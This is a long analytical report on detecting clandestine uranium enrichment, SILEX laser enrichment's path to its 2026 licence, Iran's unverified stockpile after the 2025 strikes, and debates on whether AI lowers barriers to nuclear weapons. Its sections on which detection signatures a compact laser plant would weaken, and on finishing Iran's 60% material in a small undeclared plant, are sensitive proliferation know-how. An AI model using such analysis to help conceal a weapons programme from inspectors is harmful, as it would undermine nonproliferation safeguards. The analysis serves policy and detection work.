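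Environmental sampling also began in Iraq. The IAEA recounts that inspectors at a bombed facility could not do their usual checks, so they wiped damaged equipment with cotton cloths. Laboratory analysis of the cloths found uranium at every level from depleted to highly enriched. Every process that handles uranium leaks a little, and modern instruments can measure single particles, so wiping a surface can show what was done nearby.

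The IAEA made sampling part of routine inspections in 1996. By late 1999 it had taken reference samples at 12 enrichment plants and at 77 sites with hot cells, shielded rooms where operators can handle spent fuel and separate plutonium. A particle of HEU is evidence of enrichment whether a centrifuge or a laser produced it. In 2010 IAEA inspectors practised collecting swipe samples at a mock laser enrichment site at Brookhaven.

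IAEA analysts work from a "physical model" of the nuclear industry. Goldschmidt says it covers every known process for turning uranium into weapons material and lists the equipment and materials that would indicate each one. It cannot list the special equipment for a process unknown to the people who wrote it, but it would still help with the steps that all processes share, such as getting and purifying uranium.

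The protocol gives inspectors weaker powers than they had in Iraq. Dillon, a consultant who used to work for the IAEA, judges its access rights considerably narrower than those in the monitoring plan that followed the Gulf War. The protocol also applies only in states that agree to it, and a state can stop applying it. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and applied it only for limited periods, the last ending in February 2021.

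### From the mine to the metal

To make a bomb from enriched uranium, a state has to obtain natural uranium, convert it into a suitable form, enrich it and turn the product into metal. Using lasers would change only the enrichment step, but the enrichment method also determines what the state has to buy and what form the uranium must take.

**Uranium supply.** Inspectors and intelligence agencies look for uranium mines, mills and imports. A laser plant would be almost as exposed to this search as a centrifuge plant, because it also needs tonnes of natural uranium for each bomb. But the search only works if someone monitors these sources well. Iraq imported uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, made more as a by-product of phosphate fertiliser, and concealed all of it until 1991.

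**Conversion** plants turn the purified uranium into whatever form the enrichment process uses. They handle corrosive materials and leave traces. In a January 2026 article on SILEX for CSIS, Kobe Young takes reassurance from this step, claiming that any enrichment technology must start with uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures, and so must rely on plants that the IAEA already monitors.

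That is true of SILEX and centrifuges, but not of enrichment in general. The atomic-vapour laser method that Livermore and the French developed starts with uranium metal, and Iraq's electromagnetic machines used uranium tetrachloride, as Thorne notes. An analyst who accepted the claim might see no hexafluoride and wrongly conclude that a country was not enriching uranium. Traditional safeguards would still apply, because they cover uranium in any chemical form once it is pure enough to enrich. A conversion plant would therefore remain a signature for every known method, though analysts would have to look for different kinds of plant.

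**Purchases** would probably become a weaker signature, because lasers and optics have many civilian buyers, while supplier countries tightly control the special materials that centrifuges need. Their record is already mixed. Intelligence on Khan's sales helped to expose Libya's programme, but Iraq ran a buying network that inspectors later described as large, secure, well funded and highly successful. If suitable lasers remain rare, an order for one could still stand out.

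**Buildings and power.** A laser plant would change these signs more than any others. CSIS expects that one could pass for an ordinary industrial building, without the long halls of machines that analysts associate with centrifuges. NTI adds that lower electricity use would give outsiders less to observe. Both are probably right when the comparison is with a large centrifuge plant. But centrifuges had already removed much of this signature, as Kemp's small plant shows, and none of the seven discoveries rested on floor space or power use alone.

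An enrichment programme needs engineers, technicians and managers for years, and any of them may defect, talk, or stop publishing in a way that colleagues notice. A laser plant would be at least as exposed to this risk, because fewer people in the world have the relevant experience. Iran had to bring in foreign scientists for its laser laboratory. Human sources have a good record. Exiles named Natanz, and photographs taken from the ground helped to convince intelligence agencies that the building in Syria was a reactor.

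**Traces.** A laser plant that handles uranium would contaminate its surroundings as other plants do. A smaller plant holding less uranium might release less, which would make it harder to detect by sampling at a distance but would matter much less for a swipe taken inside the building. To get inside, inspectors need a reason to ask and a government that agrees. The Additional Protocol also allows wide-area sampling, but only after the IAEA's board has approved the method.

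**Metal and weapon.** Making uranium metal and building a weapon do not depend on how the uranium was enriched, so using a laser would not change the signs these steps leave. Those signs were never strong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) point out that weapon work can take place in small laboratories, which is why governments have concentrated on detecting the production of fissile material. Iraq directed its weapon design from two buildings in central Baghdad, which inspectors found only after a tip.

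A compact laser plant would make satellite images less useful and purchases harder to interpret, but it would do little to hide the uranium, the staff or the contamination. CSIS and NTI focus mostly on the detection methods that would become weaker, which makes detection sound more dependent on large buildings than it has been.

The other main concern in both articles is that a process with fewer steps could shorten the time a state needs to make HEU. This is only partly right. With fewer steps, a plant produces its first highly enriched uranium sooner after it starts up, but the time it takes to collect enough for a bomb depends on the plant's total capacity. A plant built to make 25 kilograms a year needs about a year to make enough for one bomb, however few steps it uses. A state would save more time if a laser plant were quicker to build, but neither article offers evidence about that.

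The two assessments largely agree, but their agreement adds little confidence because both rely on what the developers say about SILEX. CSIS admits that independent verification of GLE's claims "remains limited". NTI writes that the technology "would certainly lower the barrier for a motivated actor", but "probably" would have been fairer, since "certainly" is hard to reconcile with NTI's own view that the need for expertise and powerful lasers would remain a serious obstacle.

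CSIS and NTI make better recommendations than forecasts. CSIS recommends that export controls explicitly cover laser enrichment, that inspectors get sampling methods and training designed for it, and that a public risk assessment replace studies of older machines. NTI would also require states to tell the IAEA more about their laser work. That seems the most useful of these ideas, because laboratory research has stayed hidden longest. But hospitals, factories and universities all use lasers, and a rule broad enough to catch every relevant project could overwhelm inspectors with harmless declarations.

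### Using AI to look for secret plants

AI may help analysts sort through that much information. Allison and Herzog, who also modelled the race between concealment and detection, describe several uses already under way. National intelligence agencies run pattern-recognition software over trade, shipping and financial records to find illicit purchases. The IAEA is applying machine learning to remote monitoring and inspections, and software can flag unusual events in surveillance video so that inspectors need not watch all of it. Analysts also use AI to examine satellite images, including thermal images that show heat from reactors or enrichment plants.

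Software that combines thermal images with AI has shown early promise, but it still has trouble finding nuclear sites by itself because governments deliberately disguise them. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests has an easier task. It uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and its software can be trained on thousands of past earthquakes and a long record of tests. Secret enrichment plants have been so few and so varied that a program has hardly any examples to learn from.

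False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose software screened 100,000 industrial buildings for one hidden plant and wrongly flagged one building in a thousand. Analysts would have about a hundred false leads and at most one correct one. They could not ask to inspect them all, but they could compare the list with purchases, staff movements and uranium imports. AI is likely to help most by connecting weak clues that different people now hold. This approach would suit the search for laser enrichment fairly well, since no single clue may be obvious.

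Inspectors have been slow to adopt such tools. Allison and Herzog blame concerns about sovereignty and commercial secrecy, long validation procedures, bureaucratic inertia and a lack of money. They also note that detection has tended to improve suddenly after crises. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of Khan's network led governments to combine trade and shipping data. Some of the caution is reasonable, because an accusation based on a software error could do damage. The IAEA's software also needs data from inspections, cameras and declarations, which a government can cut off.

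### Iran after June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States struck three sites on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

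Seventeen months later, inspectors had still not seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had announced. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of 13 November in which the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network there.

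In February 2021, Iran stopped applying a rule that requires a state to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Under the older version of the rule, a state has to provide the design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where it made centrifuges. The inspectors can therefore give no information about how many centrifuges Iran now has, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

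The uranium is the more urgent problem. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% uranium-235, and inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms. At 60%, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Western governments and the IAEA believe most of it survived, according to a February 2026 Reuters story in ThePrint. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Iran likely transferred highly enriched uranium to Isfahan before the June strikes* (2026) analyses a satellite image that shows a truck carrying 18 containers at a tunnel entrance four days before the bombing. It concludes that Iran may have moved all its HEU to Isfahan.

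The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of HEU within a month. At the end of July 2025 it told Iran that a check was already overdue. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. In early 2026 commercial satellite images showed vehicles regularly at the Isfahan tunnel entrance and activity at the bombed enrichment sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) states that without access the agency could not confirm what the activity at those enrichment sites was for. The images helped show inspectors where to look, but could not show how much uranium was underground.

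The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum meant to end the war, and the IAEA's director general expected his inspectors to return, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports. By November they had not returned to any of the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and insisted that there was no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran had argued in February that normal inspections were untenable while it was under threat of attack.

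Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002 and the one at Fordow since 2009, and inspectors had measured the uranium enriched to 60% almost to the kilogram. Exposure gave other governments more than twenty years to bargain, impose sanctions, sabotage equipment and eventually use force. The warning was very valuable, since Iran still had no bomb in June 2025, but it did not stop Iran from accumulating the material.

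The other discoveries also led to very different results. War and intrusive inspections ended Iraq's programme, Libya traded its programme away, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor. Inspectors caught North Korea in 1992, but it still tested a bomb in 2006. The results depended at least as much on what other governments were able and willing to do as on how early they knew.

A small plant could also achieve more if it started with Iran's missing stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%. That uranium has already had most of the enrichment work that weapon-grade material requires, so a plant far too small to start from natural uranium could do the rest. It would need no new mine, imports or conversion of natural uranium, any of which could otherwise still reveal a laser plant. Inspectors can rule out this use of the stockpile only by finding it and measuring it again.

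## SILEX from demonstration to licence, 2013 to 2026

SILEX is the best recent example of how long a new enrichment process can take to go from laboratory to factory. Its inventors worked out the principles in the early 1990s. Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), which holds the rights to use the process for uranium, hopes to start a commercial plant at Paducah, Kentucky, by 2030, almost forty years later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the plant on 30 November 2026, but GLE's owners have not yet decided to build it.

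Much of the delay between SILEX's demonstration and its licence had little to do with the laser technology. The developers were short of money or customers for about a quarter of that time, and a government that wanted a bomb would not have waited for funding or buyers.

### From Wilmington to Paducah

GLE received its first licence in September 2012, for a plant at Wilmington, North Carolina. By its own account, it did not finish the first phase of testing in its prototype, the Test Loop, until 2013, so it had permission to build the plant before it had finished validating the process.

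GLE never started building. Demand for enrichment fell after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and GLE put the project on hold, according to *Silex pulls out of U.S. laser enrichment projects* (2018), a post from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM). Power Magazine reports that in 2014 GLE restructured and Silex halved its workforce. In April 2016 GE-Hitachi, which controlled GLE, announced that it wanted to leave the venture, citing "evolving business priorities", according to IPFM's *GE-Hitachi to leave Silex joint venture* (2016).

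The government's gaseous diffusion plant at Paducah closed in 2013, leaving a huge stock of depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment, which still contains some uranium-235. GLE also proposed to enrich this waste back to the natural level of 0.7% uranium-235 and sell it in competition with newly mined uranium. In November 2016 the Department of Energy agreed to sell GLE about 300,000 tonnes of the waste, according to NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*, though later accounts say 200,000.

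Despite the agreement, Silex abandoned its plan to take over GE-Hitachi's share of GLE in June 2018. It had been paying about A$600,000 a month towards GLE's operations and saw no clear source of outside funding. World Nuclear News' *Silex Systems out of GLE restructure* quotes Michael Goldsworthy, Silex's chief executive and one of the inventors, as saying that the technology had been only three years away from showing it could run continuously at full scale. By December 2020 GLE was shutting down its operations and preparing its materials for storage or disposal.

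The project survived because Silex changed its mind and agreed in 2019, with Cameco, to buy GE-Hitachi's share of GLE. The sale closed in early 2021, after the US government approved it. Silex now owns 51% of GLE and Cameco owns 49%. NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)* records that GLE gave up the Wilmington licence on 5 January 2021 as part of the transfer.

The enrichment market recovered after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Western power companies looked for fuel from outside Russia. By August 2026 the long-term price of enrichment had reached about $180 per separative work unit (SWU), according to Silex's *Full Year Operational Update* (2026).

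### The demonstration of 2025

GLE began large-scale enrichment tests at Wilmington in May 2025, according to Silex's *Annual Report 2025*. World Nuclear News' *Pivotal laser enrichment demonstration testing under way* reports that GLE expected to produce hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. GLE makes reactor fuel, which is mostly uranium-238, so this is not comparable with the same amount of weapons material. It is still far more than the milligrams that Iranian and South Korean scientists made with lasers.

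In October 2025 GLE and Silex announced that an independent assessor had confirmed "technology readiness level 6". The scale measures a technology's maturity in nine steps, and level 6 means that a pilot plant has worked under realistic conditions. Silex identifies the assessor only as "a leading Fortune 1000 technology provider", and the result triggered a $5 million payment from GLE to Silex. Neither fact makes the result wrong, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

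Level 7 requires GLE to show that full-sized commercial equipment works. In August 2026, GLE was still designing and demonstrating that equipment. Goldsworthy had expected a full-scale demonstration by about 2021, so his forecast was at least five years too early. The shutdown explains some of the error, as he may have assumed that the work would be funded.

### Why the application has several dates

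GLE applied in two parts. It sent the NRC an environmental report in December 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *GLE submits full application for laser enrichment facility licence*, and an updated version on 13 June 2025. It completed the application on 27 June with an analysis of safety and safeguards. The NRC checked that the documents were complete and accepted them for formal review on 4 August. *KY Uranium Enrichment Plant Gains License Approval* (gHale, 2026) mistakenly gives 4 August as the day GLE applied.

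GLE also filed its Wilmington application in two parts, the environmental report in January 2009 and the rest in June. World Nuclear News' *Laser enrichment one step closer as licence issued* dates the application to January.

The NRC says the review took 16 months, which is right if the count starts in August 2025, but it took 17 months from the completed application and 23 from the first environmental report. The Wilmington review took 39 and about 44 months from those same two stages, so the later review took roughly half as long on either count. Newsroom America's *NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Kentucky* (2026) reports that the NRC is streamlining its work under new executive orders and the ADVANCE Act. GLE had also expected a quicker review because the NRC had approved its technology once before.

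The NRC published a draft environmental statement in March 2026. World Nuclear News' *Regulatory milestone for US laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the final version, published in October, recommended a licence. The NRC issued the licence on 30 November, when Silex was still expecting it in early 2027.

### What GLE may build, and what it has not decided

GLE is now licensed to provide up to 6 million SWU of enrichment a year and to produce up to 2,000 tonnes a year of natural-grade uranium from the waste. It is allowed to enrich uranium to at most 8% uranium-235, the same limit as in 2012 and well below the threshold for highly enriched uranium (HEU). This legal limit is little guide to what the machines could do. The licensed capacity is about 1,200 times the 5,000 SWU that a programme would need each year to make one bomb a year.

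The licence the NRC announced in 2026 was its second for a commercial laser enrichment plant, although the headline said it had licensed the "World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant" (NRC, 2026). The earlier licence was for Wilmington. GE Hitachi (2012) called that plant "first-of-a-kind", and World Nuclear News later described its licence as the first granted anywhere for a full-scale laser enrichment plant. The 2026 headline makes sense if "first" refers to the plant, because nobody has yet built a commercial one, and GLE's Paducah plant would be the first if it is built.

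The plant is estimated to cost $1.76 billion (Kentucky governor's office, 2026, *Global Laser Enrichment Announces Single Largest Investment in Western Kentucky History*). Mercer calculates that this is $293 per SWU of annual capacity (2026, *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*). Urenco has spent more than $5 billion on its centrifuge plant in New Mexico, or about $1,160 per SWU. On those figures, laser capacity appears to cost about a quarter as much, but the laser figure is an estimate and Urenco's is actual spending. It also isn't clear that $1.76 billion would pay for the full 6 million SWU. GLE's own cost figures are confidential.

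NRC's draft *Environmental Impact Statement for the Global Laser Enrichment, LLC License Application* (March 2026) gives the timetable. GLE would prepare the site and build between 2026 and 2030, begin operating in 2030 and reach full output in 2036. Silex plans to start with the waste, so the first product would be uranium at the natural 0.7%. Making reactor fuel would need additional enrichment capacity.

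This schedule looks optimistic. Urenco, which has run centrifuges for decades, allows six years from announcing its next plant to starting production. GLE allows about four years from licence to production, with a technology that the NRC's draft describes as "still under development".

No one has yet committed the money to build the plant. In August 2026 GLE and its owners were still working out the scope of a feasibility study and the criteria for an investment decision, and World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) describes that decision as still ahead. Cameco agreed in September to buy everything the plant produces, according to Silex's *Global Laser Enrichment*. The deal helps, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a contract with a power company would be, because Cameco already owns almost half of GLE.

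The US government has also been cautious about SILEX. ANS's *LIS Technologies to invest $1.38B in Oak Ridge* reports that in January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded about $28 million to GLE and $900 million to Orano. Orano plans to use centrifuges rather than lasers.

### Where the decades went

The table splits the time from invention to planned first output into periods, according to what seems to have delayed the project most in each. The dates come from the companies and the NRC. The division into periods is a judgement, because several things were usually happening at once.

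| Period | What happened | Main constraint | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s to 1999 | Invention and laboratory work in Sydney | Physics | About 8 |
| 1999 to 2003 | Development with USEC, which gave up | Engineering and cost | 4 |
| 2003 to 2006 | Search for a new partner | Finance | 3 |
| 2006 to 2014 | General Electric's licence deal, Test Loop, first validation | Engineering | 8 |
| 2014 to 2021 | Cutbacks, withdrawals and a change of owner | Market and finance | 7 |
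| 2021 to 2025 | Work up to the large-scale demonstration | Engineering | About 5 |
| 2025 to 2030 | Full-sized equipment and construction, as planned | Engineering and construction | About 4 |

Of the 39 years, physics takes up about 8, engineering before the final stage takes up 17, and finance and the market take up 10. The last four years are a forecast. Regulation has no row of its own because the two licence reviews, which took about four and a half years in total, ran while engineers were testing the process. Regulation's clearest direct effect was to delay the sale of GE-Hitachi's share, which needed government approval.

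The market figure is the least certain. Companies would rather blame the market than their own technology, and a process as cheap as SILEX was supposed to be might have won customers even in a slump. The seven years also included technical work. Power Magazine reports that early in 2016 Silex credited GE-Hitachi's team with "significant progress" on the process. Some of the time in the market row therefore belongs under engineering, though the sources do not show exactly how much.

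### What better design could have shortened

Better design could have helped most with the 25 years of physics and engineering. A team that could predict how its equipment would behave would have built fewer versions of it. It would still have had to make the lasers, run uranium through the machines and wait to see what broke. Cutting the 25 years by a quarter to a half would have saved roughly six to twelve years. These fractions are assumptions, and the sources give no breakdown of how the engineers spent their time.

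The effect on finance is harder to estimate and could have been large. A process ready in 2008 would have reached the market before Fukushima, when General Electric was keen to build. Instead, when the market slumped, SILEX had a licence but no finished machine, and it lost seven more years. Saving a few years in the laboratory could therefore have saved many more afterwards. It might also have made little difference, since even a cheap process finished in 2014 might have had to wait for customers.

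Better design would have done little to shorten the reviews, which became faster because the NRC changed how it works and had seen the technology before. It would also have helped only modestly with construction, most of which is ordinary industrial building.

### A government that does not need a profit

A weapons programme may take far less time than SILEX has. A government that wanted one bomb a year would not need investors, a licence or a rising fuel price, so it would avoid the ten years of waiting for money. It would not need a plant the size of Paducah, and its machines could be wasteful and unreliable by commercial standards if they ran for long enough.

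That leaves the time needed to make the process work at a small scale, which the public evidence limits only loosely. In 2005, more than ten years after the invention, Lyman judged the equipment unable to make significant amounts of HEU. By 2013 GLE had validated the process in its prototype, and by 2025 it had run a pilot plant. The physics and engineering took about 20 years if the prototype was already good enough for one bomb a year, or about 25, leaving out the years of finance trouble, if only the pilot plant was.

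A government could also work faster than Silex did. The wartime builders of K-25 built it in under two years, even though they started with an unfinished design. Silex was a small company with an uncertain income for long periods. A later developer would also know that laser enrichment works.

Silex's work on silicon suggests that an experienced team can build a small laser enrichment plant within a few years. The company started a project to enrich silicon for quantum computers in August 2023, finished building the plant in June 2026, and expects the first samples in early 2027, about three and a half years after the start. The plant should make up to 20 kilograms a year. Silicon is a much easier case than uranium, because about 92% of natural silicon is already the isotope that customers want. The builders also had thirty years of practice. Even so, the project suggests that most of the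 forty years went into learning how to do laser enrichment and finding someone to pay for it, rather than into building a plant.

Other facts suggest that a weapons programme would be slower. One of the two inventors still runs Silex, and the company had American and Australian government support and open access to Western suppliers. Iran's laser work in Tehran stalled once its foreign experts left. A weapons programme would also have to reach about 90% uranium-235, far above the 8% that GLE has permission to make, and work in secret.

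A sensible estimate is therefore that a capable state starting from nothing would need between several years and about twenty to develop laser enrichment, a range too wide to be much use to a planner. Even the low end is no better than the two years that Kemp estimates countries needed, on average, to develop a simple centrifuge. On present evidence, a government in a hurry would still do better with centrifuges.

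### What would narrow the range

The most useful missing fact is the year in which GLE's equipment could first have done 5,000 SWU of work in twelve months. If people with security clearance published that year, which they could do without explaining how the machines work, the gap between commercial and military lead times would be much easier to estimate. It would be just as useful to know whether the same equipment could practically have produced weapon-grade uranium, because a plant can be productive at 5% enrichment and still be poorly suited to 90%.

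Spending and staff records would also help. GLE and Silex must know roughly how many people worked on the process each year, and when work stopped because money ran out. If a small team took twenty years, a government could shorten that time by hiring more people, which would be harder if thousands had already been working on it.

A second developer's progress would be the best test of why SILEX took so long. LIS Technologies, an American company, plans to invest $1.38 billion in laser enrichment at Oak Ridge and promises "faster deployment" than existing methods allow. If it has a working pilot plant within a few years, then much of the time SILEX took was due to being first. If it takes fifteen years, then the main obstacle is the engineering, and a weapons programme would probably face most of the same difficulties.

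## How AI might lower each barrier: the arguments from 2019 to 2025

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagined a world in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. In his story Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Under this invented physics, a bomb needs no uranium, no plant and no trained staff, so none of the real barriers exists.

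Bostrom then considers how a government could respond. It could ban nuclear physics, but the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after bombs had destroyed a few cities, and some people would hide theirs. In the scenario he calls optimistic, people flee the cities and live under constant surveillance. He writes that we were lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

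He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most are useful or only moderately harmful, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, largely because fissile material is so hard to produce. People who worry about AI think it could help someone find an easier method much faster than the developers of SILEX found theirs.

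### A bomb that takes five people a year

Bostrom also describes a "moderately easy" version, in which five semi-skilled people work for a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons, less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. He doubts this would threaten civilisation and thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction.

The difference is the number of attacks. Bostrom assumes that any large population includes a few people who would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. If almost anyone can build a powerful bomb in an afternoon, a tiny fraction of humanity could carry out hundreds of attacks. If building one takes five people a year of work, the would-be attacker has to find four others who will stay with the project and keep quiet about it, and they end up with one small weapon. Fewer groups would finish, and each would do less damage.

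Bostrom also sets a very high threshold for the devastation of civilisation. It requires the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in the world economy that lasts over a decade. If each device killed 100,000 people, which is a high figure for such a small bomb, killing 1.2 billion would take 12,000 devices and 60,000 person-years of work. The economic threshold might be much easier to reach, because people would start leaving cities after the first few attacks. Bostrom does not estimate how many attacks it would take to reach that threshold.

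A world below the threshold could still lose several cities. Bostrom expects the threat from well-funded terrorists to rise substantially in this version, and he names al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Both had tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. He thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same five people could instead use their year to make a germ that kills billions after a single release. Each bomb destroys only one place, so bombs would have to be much easier to make than such a germ to be equally dangerous.

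The real world may not need many more people than Bostrom's moderately easy version. Kemp estimated that a few dozen people could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year, compared with five in Bostrom's version. But Kemp's people are skilled, and they depend on conditions that a state can provide and on colleagues who can turn the plant's product into a weapon. AI would have to reduce those needs too before the real world resembled Bostrom's version.

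### Material

AI helps least with this barrier. Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year surveying and interviewing experts, mostly people who advise governments, about how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded their study, *Revolution or Evolution?*, which summarises its findings on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", because AI can help people who already have a programme but cannot itself produce fissile material.

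They accept that AI could help a buyer manage supplies or obtain them covertly. A better enrichment process would also waste less uranium, but even a perfect one would cut the amount needed by only about two-thirds. A programme would still have to find tonnes of a material that inspectors track.

A more radical possibility is a weapon that needs no fissile material. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI could help states that already have nuclear weapons develop pure-fusion warheads. If that happened and the design spread, the world would be closer to Bostrom's story than any enrichment process could bring it. But Allison and Herzog mention the idea in a single sentence and give no reason to think it feasible. The United States tried for forty years without producing a credible design, and AI could succeed only if physics allows a device small enough to use, which nobody has shown.

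### Equipment and new processes

The case that AI could lower the barrier is stronger for equipment. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examined how much of what AI already did in ordinary industry would carry over to making nuclear material. It found uses in detecting faults, improving designs and discovering new methods.

Fault-detection software learns what a machine's readings look like during normal operation and raises an alarm when they drift, so engineers can fix the machine before it breaks. Optimisation software tries many combinations of settings or shapes and picks the best one. Engineers have used it on racing cars, computer chips and diesel pistons, and according to the article, researchers had applied it to enrichment equipment as early as 2002. He and Degtyarev thought both techniques were ready for nuclear plants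 if operators had enough data from their own machines.

Fault-detection software has to learn from long periods of normal running, so it helps most where the machines already work. An established operator such as Urenco has decades of records. Iran's laser laboratory in Tehran, which stalled because one part or another kept failing, had few periods of normal running after its foreign experts left.

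In 2023, He and Degtyarev thought discovery had the greatest potential, and that it might produce new ways of separating isotopes, but they judged it to be at an early stage in the nuclear sciences. They cited AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a precedent. AlphaFold was trained on a public archive of well over 100,000 shapes measured in laboratories. No comparable archive exists for enrichment, where governments and companies keep most of the useful measurements secret.

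AI might not need such an archive if it could reason from basic physics, as Snyder did when he modelled a laser plant from unclassified information. In 2025, Allison and Herzog cited new proofs, chemical reaction mechanisms and algorithms as evidence against the once common view that AI can only recombine what people have already written. AI has advanced considerably in mathematics since then. It now seems reasonable to expect that AI could propose enrichment methods nobody has tried and rule out most of the bad ones by calculation.

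Somebody would then have to build the candidates that survived. A computer can check a whole proof, but Livermore had to build a pilot plant to find out what its laser process would cost. Bajema and Zarka make the same point about weapons in general, that real equipment often reveals flaws no simulation predicted. Better simulations would reduce the number of surprises, but they would help least with a new process, because nobody would have measurements to check the simulation against.

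Bajema and Zarka also ask what problem AI would solve for a weapons programme. Existing methods of making fissile material work, and the experts they interviewed thought that most people who seek such weapons prefer methods they know. A government that wants a bomb quickly has little reason to risk using an untested process. Fuel companies do have a reason to look for a new process, since a cheaper one would be worth a lot of money at today's enrichment prices. If AI leads to a radically better method, a civilian laboratory may well develop it first, and a weapons programme could then copy a process already shown to work.

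### The earlier alarm about 3D printing

People said similar things about 3D printing, or additive manufacturing, in which a machine builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. A 2015 Washington Post headline about printed guns continued, "Next it Will be Nuclear Weapons. Really." Officials were worried too, and a Carnegie Endowment article (2019) collects their warnings. In 2017 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, thought better printers could open "new and worrisome pathways to nuclear weapons". The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought such printers might let a state move towards the bomb faster and more secretly.

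The concern was reasonable because export controls work by stopping special parts at the border, and a state that can print a part from a file doesn't need to import it. But experts at a 2018 meeting of the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, concluded that the risks were "mostly theoretical at this point" and that the export-control groups seemed to be ahead of the problem.

Montgomery writes that the technology disappointed because printers were slow and struggled with large components, people still had to do much of the work before and after printing by hand, and engineers knew less about how printed parts would behave than about machined ones. He quotes a German parliamentary assessment that called ideas about the technology's performance and effects "often highly exaggerated". He expects advanced states that already have nuclear weapons to benefit most. He also writes that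 there is no evidence that printing has increased the risk of proliferation, though the study he cites for this dates from 2017.

AI might solve some of these problems, because software can adjust a printer as it works and check the result for flaws. Bajema and Zarka think such improvements could make it easier for a new programme to produce components. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, warns that combining AI with printing raises new proliferation concerns. It also warns that export controls leave gaps, because they apply to printing mainly where it overlaps with other technologies.

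The printing episode is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about a newly fashionable technology, but it is weaker evidence about AI itself. A printer replaces one step in making one part, while AI could contribute to every stage from the first calculation to the repair of a broken machine, and it has improved much faster than printers did. The lesson that carries over best is that the file was easier to get than the right machine, the right material, and the knowledge to judge whether the finished part was good enough to use.

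### The dispute over know-how

Allison and Herzog expect AI to supply much of the skill that new programmes have lacked. A language model trained on scientific papers and manuals could guide inexperienced staff through work that used to need a veteran. Nobody would have to build a model for this purpose, because companies already improve their general models at mathematics, coding and science, which customers pay for. A model sold for spreadsheets or drug discovery therefore also improves at relevant skills. Allison and Herzog write that, in the worst case, AI could rival a whole weapon design team within a few years.

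That worst case is about design, which was never the main obstacle. The young physicists of the Nth Country Experiment designed a weapon using public information and working part-time. AI would matter much more if it could replace the people who keep an enrichment plant running, but their evidence for this is thinner. They argue that language models may guide decisions about centrifuge plants, reactors and reprocessing, but experienced operators do more than advise on decisions.

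Montgomery doubts that new tools spread so easily. He divides the process into four stages: a technology reaches new users, they put it to work, they fit it into their existing programme, and other governments react. The process can fail at any stage, since users may lack the tacit knowledge or industrial base, their organisation may be too rigid or badly run to change, and foreign governments may tighten controls or sabotage the programme. He expects AI, 3D printing and remote sensing to have a small net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, because earlier technologies did.

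Montgomery's best example is the slow progress of Khan's customers, who received plans that did not explain the designers' choices. This may be a worse precedent for AI than he suggests, since users can question an AI model, unlike a blueprint, and a good model might work out the missing reasons. He offers little direct evidence about how weapons programmes would use AI, and most of what he writes about AI concerns its use in detection.

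Allison and Herzog similarly reply that centrifuges were unfamiliar hardware, whereas AI is a general product that people everywhere already use, so most states will have skilled users before they start. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the army's drone force. The comparison makes their argument look stronger than it is, because those hobbyists had spent years flying and repairing the same kind of machine that the army needed. No hobby gives people that kind of experience with enrichment plants, and skill with a chatbot is not a close substitute for it.

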